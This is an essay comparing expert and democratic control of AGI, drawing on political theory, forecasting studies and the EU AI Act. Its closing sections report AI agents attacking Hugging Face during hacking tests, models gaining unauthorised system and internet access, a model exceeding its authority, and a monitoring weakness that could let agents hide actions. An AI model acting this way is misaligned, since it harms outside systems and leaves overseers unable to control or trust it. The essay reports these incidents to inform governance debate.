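# Technocratic versus Democratic Governance of Artificial General Intelligence, and How Researchers' Backgrounds Shape the Preference

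## What do technocratic and democratic governance of AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to build it, and it would affect people who had no part in that choice. Someone has to decide whether the companies may go ahead, and on what terms. Under technocratic governance, people chosen for their expertise make the binding decisions, and voters and their representatives have little direct control over them. Under democratic governance, the public decides, or leaves the decision to bodies that it can authorise, question and replace. Many arrangements mix the two. Computer scientists and engineers seem to lean towards expert control and philosophers towards public control, though the evidence for this is thin.

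### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, which matters for governance because any rule that applies "at AGI" needs a test for it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its cognitive skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. They propose measuring breadth and depth with batteries of cognitive tests that people already take. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more broadly, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, so whoever chooses the definition also determines when the rule takes effect.

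*Will vs. Reason* (Caramani, 2017) treats technocracy as a form of representation in which voters entrust authority to experts, who work out the general interest by reasoning. This assumes that there is a single general interest. Caramani points out that populists make the same assumption, but their leaders claim to find that interest in the will of the people. For AGI, the assumption looks safe where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as preventing engineered pandemics, but much weaker on the question of who gets the money.

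The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy defines it broadly as collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". This definition does not require equality at every stage, so a parliament that hires scientists to draft its safety standards can still be democratic.

That leaves room for delegation, in which an elected body gives experts a defined power that it can review or withdraw. Central banks and market regulators, for example, print money, grant licences and impose fines, although no elected politician heads them and no parliament controls them directly, as *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* explains.

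Whether delegation counts as democratic depends on whether the elected body could in practice take the power back. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) draws together studies of courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America. Politicians often attacked these bodies in public, but they did not cut the bodies' formal powers widely or for long, and frequently expanded them. Some politicians used the controls they already had. The United States, for example, tried to paralyse the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments to its appeals body. A democrat could take these findings as a sign that delegation works or that it is very hard to undo. The paper also stresses that delegated decisions are never merely technical, since an interest rate affects savers and borrowers differently. An AI regulator's decisions would also affect some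 groups differently from others.

Accountability is a narrower idea than its everyday use suggests. For Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, it is a relationship between an actor and a forum, and it has three stages:

- Information. The actor must tell the forum what it did, and explain and justify it.
- Debate. The forum can question the actor and challenge the account.
- Judgement. The forum can approve or condemn the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation, but they have to be possible.

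A company that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but Bovens doesn't count this as accountability unless a particular body has the standing to question the company. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation, such as consulting the public before building something, because participation informs a decision, while accountability follows one.

The forum can be a court or a professional association rather than the public or its elected representatives, so experts can be accountable to other experts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the three conditions to six arrangements for governing AI and rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices as strong. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order a recall. Rost acknowledges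 that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the case shows that expert control and accountability can coexist.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative sense from the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. A poll in which most people say they trust AI companies would be evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it would not settle whether the companies have any right to decide. Some theorists base that right on who takes part in a decision (input legitimacy), and others on how good its results are (output legitimacy). The case for governance by experts rests mainly on results.

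### Two things that sound like democratic governance

AI companies often say that they are "democratising AI", and they usually mean something else. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings in circulation:

- Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to get hold of.
- Democratising development means helping more people to build and modify AI, for instance by sharing models openly.
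- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns.
- Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share AI, and who profits.

Technocrats and democrats disagree only about governance. The other three senses are about access, which the public might well vote to limit. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it themselves, and anyone who had it could use it to search for new toxins. A democratic decision to restrict the tool would make its use less "democratic" in the companies' sense.

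The two ideas are easy to confuse. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, justified giving away its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that he was defending the release, and had not addressed how such a decision should be made or by whom. Stability AI, also an unelected entity, made the decision itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that he wants the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely shared. Those are three of the four meanings, and a company could share the benefits and access fully while keeping governance to itself.

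Government by AI is also distinct from the governance of AI. Courts in several US states use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult one such tool, COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. The software takes part in governing people when judges consult it, while the court's conditions are a way of governing the software. Deciding whether AI systems should ever hold public power doesn't settle who should control the companies that build them.

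### Five decisions inside one question

"Who should control AGI?" bundles together decisions on which the same person may hold different views.

- Whether to build it at all. The options include a ban and a conditional permission, and people who would never use the system have a stake in the answer.
- How fast to go. Many people in the industry treat faster progress as a plain good. Seger and colleagues caution that safety policy may struggle to keep up with it, which would be a reason for restraint.
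- What level of risk is acceptable. An expert can estimate that a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The estimate contains no information about whether one in a thousand is too high.
- Which values the system follows. An AI that gives advice to millions of people needs some working idea of fairness, and cultures differ over what is fair.
- Who benefits. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies bind themselves in advance to give away a meaningful share of their profits in any year when those profits exceed, say, one per cent of the world's economic output.

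Expertise matters more for some questions on this list than for others. Engineers know things about speed and risk that nobody else knows. They have no special standing on how to divide the gains, although economists can say what a given scheme would probably do. So a person can consistently want scientists to estimate the danger, a parliament to decide how much danger is too much, and a global assembly to divide the money. Someone who answers "the experts" or "the people" to all five questions needs a separate reason for each answer.

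### Three kinds of expert control and three kinds of democratic control

Control by a company's own researchers leaves the decision to the people who know the system best, but who also work for the firm that stands to profit from it. An independent agency gives the decision to technically trained public officials acting under a law written by a legislature, as the FDA's staff do. An international scientific body would draw its experts from many countries and act under a treaty. Rost compares this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. These arrangements differ so much that a general preference for expert control hardly identifies a policy, since a person may trust scientists in general but distrust those on the company's payroll.

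Democratic control is just as varied. Elected legislatures already exist and can make binding law, but Seger and colleagues warn that political quarrels can stall established institutions and that their reach stops at the borders of democratic states. A referendum puts a question to every voter directly. A citizens' panel is a group of lay people, usually drawn by lot to resemble the wider population. Its members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate and make recommendations.

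Choosing panel members by lot matters because people who turn up to an open consultation have selected themselves and have a weak claim to speak for anyone else. Companies can commission these panels, as governments can. Meta, which owns Facebook, ran national and transnational trials, then a nearly global one. But a company that commissions a panel keeps its power over the decision unless it has promised to obey the result.

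Some bodies are neither clearly technocratic nor clearly democratic. The Partnership on AI brings together universities, charities, media organisations and companies, and has produced non-binding agreements on generative AI. Its members represent organisations and were neither elected by the public nor chosen by lot.

### One decision, six ways of making it

Suppose a company finishes training a model, and its testers find that it can design toxic compounds well enough to help someone make a chemical weapon. The model has therefore passed a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy or a law calls for extra precautions. The same ability would help researchers find medicines. The company could publish the model for anyone to download, sell supervised access to vetted laboratories, or keep it in-house.

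Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) is close to irreversible, and limiting who receives them can fail. In 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later they had leaked online.

| Form of control | Who decides about release | What the public can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own researchers | An internal safety team, subject to the company's management | Complain, boycott, or press for a law |
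| Independent agency | Agency scientists, within limits set by statute | Go to court, or get the legislature to change the statute |
| International scientific body | Scientists acting under a treaty | Press their own government to renegotiate or leave |
| Elected legislature | Elected members, most likely through a general rule passed beforehand | Vote them out |
| Referendum | The voters | Campaign for another vote |
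| Citizens' panel | Lay members recommend; whoever convened them decides, unless it agreed in advance to be bound | Press the convening body to accept or reject the advice |

Under company control, the firm wrote the threshold, ran the tests and will collect the revenue. Its staff may be honest and right, but no outside forum can make them explain themselves, so two of Bovens's three stages of accountability are missing. They are also deciding under pressure from a rival's launch date.

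An agency supplies the missing stages. It can demand the test results, question the company and refuse permission, and the legislature can call the agency to answer for its decisions. But if the statute forbids "unreasonable risk" without defining it, the agency's unelected scientists end up deciding how many extra deaths a new class of medicines is worth. An international body would have the same problem and be further removed from voters, but its decisions could cover more countries. A national refusal does little if a company in another country releases a similar model a month later.

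A legislature would be poorly placed to judge a single model, because its members cannot run the tests and would have to rely on people who can. It would do better to set a rule in advance, such as no public release above a stated level of risk, and have an agency measure the risk. A referendum also suits a general question, such as whether companies may publish models with a particular capability, but it is a poor way to assess a technical file. A panel can consider more detail because its members have time to hear from the chemists, security specialists and patients' groups. It could recommend supervised access for laboratories, an option that a yes-or-no ballot might leave out.

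A sensible compromise is for the public to set the acceptable level of risk, through one of these routes, and for experts to test whether the model exceeds it. But testing also involves judgments about acceptable risk, because the testers have to choose which kinds of misuse to try, how long to keep trying, and what to conclude when the results are uncertain. A tester who says "safe enough" after a week has made part of the public's decision for it. A democrat who accepts the compromise therefore still needs some way to question the testers. Technocrats can accept it only by conceding that the acceptable level of risk is not a technical matter.

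Today the decision would fall mostly to the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly limit what it may choose. But Rost judged in 2026 that, in practice, companies' voluntary commitments still governed the most capable systems.

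## Do experts judge better than the public?

If the public is to set the acceptable level of risk and leave experts to test against it, the public has to set that level sensibly. Many technocrats doubt that it can. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about AGI require rare technical knowledge.
2. Some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous system, may be impossible to undo.
3. Most voters and politicians lack the knowledge and won't acquire it in time.
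4. Where mistakes may be permanent, the people least likely to make them should decide.

The argument that people with technical knowledge should make the decisions about AGI holds only if that knowledge makes them better at those decisions, which needs separate evidence.

### Brennan's case against ignorant voters

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan makes the general argument that citizens have a right to competent government, just as defendants have a right to a fair trial. In his view, voters who know nothing about the issues wrong everyone who has to live with the result, the way jurors who ignore the evidence wrong the defendant.

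His alternative is epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes some ways to arrange it. People might have to pass an exam to vote or to cast extra votes, and the exam could be as modest as the civics test for US citizenship. Another option is an "epistocratic council" with the power to veto any democratic decision.

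An exam like that would leave millions of people voting. Someone who wants a few hundred engineers to control AGI can use Brennan's criticism of voters, but the exam wouldn't give those engineers control. The council is closer to what they want, although it could only block decisions.

Brennan also doesn't claim that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a passage in which he grants that people can always ask an expert "who made you boss?", which is the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. A nutritionist who is right about your diet still can't force you to follow their advice. Brennan claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people authority over others. That might disqualify an ignorant voter, and it would disqualify an engineer who was incompetent at politics, but it doesn't give any engineer a right to rule.

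His earlier article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, is more cautious than the book's title. He accepts that restricting the vote is also unjust, because reasonable people could object to the restriction. He considers this less unjust than universal suffrage and thinks it would probably have better consequences, "though we do not know for sure". A similar claim about expert governance of AGI would need evidence about AI experts in particular.

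### Dahl's reply

Governments faced the same argument over nuclear weapons, where the knowledge was also rare and a mistake could also be irreversible. Robert Dahl answered it in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, took the term "guardianship" from the guardians in Plato's *Republic* and used it to mean rule by a specially qualified few. A true guardian would need to understand what is good for the community, know how to bring it about, and put that good ahead of personal gain. Dahl argued that nuclear planners could claim only the know-how, and that they had less of it than they believed.

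Dahl took his examples from the debate that followed a 1983 letter by America's Catholic bishops. People disagreed about whether a country may threaten a nuclear war that it would be wrong to fight, what firing back would achieve if Soviet missiles were already in the air, and which targets a country may choose. In a German war game of 1962, the players aimed only at military sites, but the simulated death toll was still between 10 and 15 million. Knowing how a missile works doesn't help answer any of these questions, and Dahl suspected that specialising in such weapons might dull a planner's moral sense.

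One of Dahl's examples applies to AI almost unchanged. Suppose a government can choose between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Specialists might be able to estimate the odds, but the choice also depends on how much one fears the worst case, and Dahl thought expertise could not settle that. A government might face a similar choice between one heavily guarded AGI project and several smaller ones, if the single project was less likely to fail but would do more damage if it did.

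Technocrats can reasonably argue that if engineers are as good as anyone else at moral judgement and know the facts far better, they should make better decisions overall.

People who reason equally well still disagree about how much danger to accept for how much gain, because they want different things and have different things to lose. Moral judgement is therefore unlike arithmetic, where two equally capable people should reach the same result. If a small group of engineers decided, they would follow their own preferences, however well they reasoned. Dahl made a related point about motives, quoting John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves.

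Dahl's argument allows for delegation, because he objected to authority that the people could not take back short of revolution. His argument is compatible with an agency that works under a statute, but not with a company whose AGI had put it beyond any government's control.

Dahl also questioned the planners' technical record. When the United States decided to fit several independently aimed warheads to each missile, critics relying on little more than common sense warned about the consequences. The Soviet Union then adopted multiple warheads too, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. The warning centre for North American air defence also had no reliable emergency power supply as late as 1982. These cases show that experts can make elementary mistakes, but not that the public would have made fewer, since Dahl picked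 the examples and had no comparable list of public errors.

Dahl's argument about learning is his least convincing when applied to AGI. He accepted that a self-governing people would make mistakes but thought it would learn from them, which is impossible if a mistake kills everyone. Experts have the same problem because they also improve by trial and error.

### What the reply covers

Dahl's reply is strongest on the question of who benefits from AGI. Technical training doesn't teach anyone what a fair share is, and engineers at a frontier developer often own part of the company, so they have a stake in the answer.

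The choice of values for an AI system is similar, except that developers may find that they can train some values into a system more reliably than others. The public would need to know that before choosing, but it would still have a choice to make.

Experts can supply the odds of a disaster, but they may be no better than the public at judging whether the risk is acceptable. Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option when they read this description, but most chose the gamble when logically identical options were worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Regulators, like voters, may therefore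 react differently if they hear that a model is "99.9% safe" than if they hear that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing disaster.

Deciding how fast to develop AGI calls for a more even mix of expert and public judgment. Safety researchers can assess whether their methods are keeping up with the systems. But a five-year delay might mean five more years without medicines that AGI would have helped to find, and someone who is seriously ill has reason to weigh that delay differently from a healthy 20-year-old.

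Whether to build AGI at all depends on how large the danger is. If everyone knew that AGI would kill them, they would hardly need a moral debate, because the technical finding would settle the matter. The more extreme the danger, the more people's values agree, and the more the decision depends on facts that only specialists might know. This is the most serious difficulty for Dahl, and it weakens his reply unless the specialists don't know those facts either.

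### Is anyone an expert on AGI?

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The worried group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about geopolitics, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. But a government looking for "the expert view" could get either number from people with good credentials.

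Training may not make people much better at predicting how AGI will behave. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) explains that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts tend to do well when a problem repeats, when they can break it into parts, and especially when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but nobody has built AGI yet, and people predicting its behaviour may get no feedback until it is too late to act on it.

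Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database covering 1950 to 2012. They found no sign that the predictions were converging. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of all predictions put the arrival of AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, a pattern found among both experts and non-experts. A similar spread doesn't prove similar accuracy, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts' dates.

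Two of the case studies by Armstrong and colleagues contrast a prediction by leading AI experts with a more accurate one by an outsider. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. The organisers included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, and nobody at the time was better qualified. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, wrote that the field's optimism would fade, and named the ambiguity of language and the importance of context as obstacles. He was largely right, although Armstrong and colleagues say that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable.

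Dreyfus's example offers little support for democratic governance of AGI, because one philosopher being right about AI in 1965 is very weak evidence that millions of voters would be. Armstrong and colleagues give non-experts no credit for being outsiders, and say that a non-expert's prediction has to be judged entirely on its reasoning.

### The forecasting record

Armstrong and colleagues mostly studied predictions about a distant event. More recently, forecasters have made predictions about AI that others can score within a few years, which provides some of the missing feedback.

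In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the outcomes were about AI progress: scores on three standard tests, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The specialists had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The specialists did better, but they too thought each outcome would probably not happen.

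The specialists' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their advantage there may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

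Overall, specialists working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, and the gap was as large as the one between an average performer and one at the 3rd percentile. This is strong evidence for the competence argument and against Dahl, who cited a 1980 review that found almost no benefit from expertise in forecasting.

The same results limit what a technocrat can claim. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a voter can't tell whether to believe 20% or 0.12% by checking whose recent forecasts came true.

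The institute now surveys a standing panel, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they did not rush their answers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's experts and superforecasters with members of the public, using answers from April and May 2026. Two of the questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then works out the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time.

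| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when this reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change in that score over nine months | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to those of the other two groups, so all three forecasts were probably too low. The large gap is in the longer-range forecast, where the public expects the eight-hour mark seven years later than the experts do.

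The top of the impact scale, 10, is a change comparable to the rise of humans, and electricity counts as an 8. Superforecasters' forecasts have moved closer to the experts' since 2025, while the public's have hardly changed. If AI turns out to matter as much as the experts expect, the public will have been slower to notice, but nobody can score forecasts about 2040 yet.

The experts are also far from certain about whether and when AGI will arrive. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 25% chance of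 arrival after 2065. AGI in 2039 could require a very different policy from AGI in 2065, and the experts can't say which policy the public needs.

In the same survey, about 58% of experts and 42% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. What counts as positive depends on what people want, so this gap doesn't show that the public knows less.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in its risks

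Someone can be good at building AI systems, or at predicting their test scores, without having thought much about how those systems could cause a disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that computer scientists understand the risks best, though AI researchers tend to say they do.

Field asked 111 AI professionals, most of them academics, how familiar they were with various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Many of the people who build AI might fail an exam of the kind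 Brennan proposes if it covered the theory of AI risk.

People who knew the terms were also more worried. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey supports this only weakly. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and they may have been the ones who already cared about the subject. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and knowing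 a term doesn't show that someone judges the danger well. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, usually a warning about technological risk, and their opinions barely changed. One passage provides little information, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect it to have some effect.

Some of the unfamiliarity also reflects ordinary specialisation. Among the same respondents, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a long-established tool in machine learning. Safety researchers were less familiar with such technical terms than their colleagues were. The survey fits Dahl's claim that specialists become expert in one thing and are necessarily ignorant of others. If the people who know the machines best are not the people who have studied the dangers most, lawmakers who give power to "the experts" have to specify which group they mean.

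### Can a group judge better than an expert?

This section has so far compared experts with individual members of the public. But voters decide together, and a group can be right more often than any of its members.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right falls as the group grows.

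Three voters are enough to see how it works. Let each be right 55% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 41%, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. For an odd number of voters *n*, the general formula adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

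P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. The gains add up as the group grows.

| Who decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One expert, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | about 84% |
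| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | about 16% |
| 101 voters at 55%, with errors so correlated that they are worth 11 independent voters | about 63% |
| Three independent experts, each right 80% of the time | about 90% |

So by majority vote, 101 people who are each only slightly better than a coin toss can judge better than one good expert. But this comparison is unfair to technocrats, who would be unlikely to leave AGI to one person. Three such experts voting independently do better than the 101 voters. The theorem supports asking more people, whether they are experts or members of the public.

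Pooling judgements also helped forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The medians still did not beat extending the current trend. They combined the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters, so they are evidence for pooling judgements but not for how well a public vote would do.

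Nobody has measured *p* for the public on AGI, and on some questions it could well be below one half. For example, many people might judge a chatbot safe because it is polite. If most voters share a mistake like that, adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. The remedy is to inform people before they vote, as citizens' panels are meant to do.

Independence is even harder to get. By the usual formula for correlated samples, an average correlation of only about 0.08 between voters' errors reduces 101 voters to the equivalent of 11, and even a million voters to the equivalent of about 12. Real voters watch the same news and follow the same party leaders, so a correlation of that size is easy to imagine. Experts have the same problem. If the three in the table trained in the same department and work for the same company, they may be equivalent to little more than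 one.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a case for democracy that relies less on independent votes. She argues that a group solves problems well when its members think about them differently. People with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point, where someone who sees the problem differently may be able to continue. Because nobody knows in advance whose perspective will help, it is safer to include everyone, or a random sample. She draws on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals.

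Early AI research fits Landemore's description fairly well. The Dartmouth group were brilliant people with similar assumptions, and Dreyfus saw difficulties that they had missed. But in Hong and Page's model, everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody has found it. In 1965 many AI researchers did not recognise that Dreyfus had a point, which Armstrong and colleagues partly blame on his antagonism. With AGI, people may be unable to tell a sound safety argument from a merely plausible one even after long discussion. Landemore's argument also seems to support mixing philosophers, security specialists and social scientists in one expert body almost as well as it supports including the whole public.

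Condorcet's theorem and the Hong and Page model both apply only where some answers are better than others, regardless of what the voters think. Whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is such a question, so the public's greater numbers must be weighed against the experts' greater knowledge. How to divide the profits from AGI may not be a question of this kind. If it isn't, a majority can't be right or wrong about it, and the democrat's reason for holding a vote is that the voters will live with the result.

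## Is democratic control too slow?

Democratic control may be too slow even if the public judges well. One worry is that AI changes within months while a law takes years, so a rule may no longer fit the technology by the time it applies. Another is that a country that stops to deliberate will lose the AI race to one that doesn't, and the winner will then decide for everyone.

In *How to really democratize AI*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann writes that many people accept that technology companies should decide alone because only they have the know-how, resources and speed to win an "AI arms race" against undemocratic rivals. She rejects that conclusion but grants that democratic publics tend to move slowly.

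### Five years for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The member states gave it their final approval in May 2024, and it came into force that August. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

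AI moved much faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023 while Europe was still negotiating, managed tasks of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released within days of the new duties taking effect in August 2025, managed about three and a half hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March 2026 had lowered some of the recent figures by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison.

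The slowness of democratic control matters more for some rules than for others. A list of forbidden capabilities can go out of date in a year, but a duty to report serious accidents still makes sense as models improve.

Passing the law sooner might not have helped either. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. A quick vote in 2021 would have produced a law that largely missed the systems people now worry about most. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and that later it is too entrenched to change easily.

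Lawmakers also chose some of the delay. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. A main reason was that the technical standards companies would need to follow were not ready. Committees of experts write those standards, so experts as well as parliament slowed the process.

### How fast did the companies act?

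Technocrats can cite OpenAI's response to a July 2026 incident as evidence that experts inside the companies react faster than any legislature. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

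Anthropic also stopped some work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In April, before those incidents came to light, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it found faults in more than a tenth of them. The April freeze is better evidence of voluntary caution than the summer pauses, because no public embarrassment had forced it.

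OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept within such limits better than its predecessor.

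A legislature could hardly have ordered any of these stops in time. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. No parliament works that fast, so the technocrats are right that experts have to act first in an emergency.

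But a company that can stop within an hour can also restart whenever it chooses. On 1 October, OpenAI resumed the training it had paused in September, and it announced this on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had used the pause to tighten security and have its own agents look for ways to escape. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

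The summer and autumn pauses also came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Quick reactions limit the damage only from failures that staff have noticed.

### Eighty-three days to send an email

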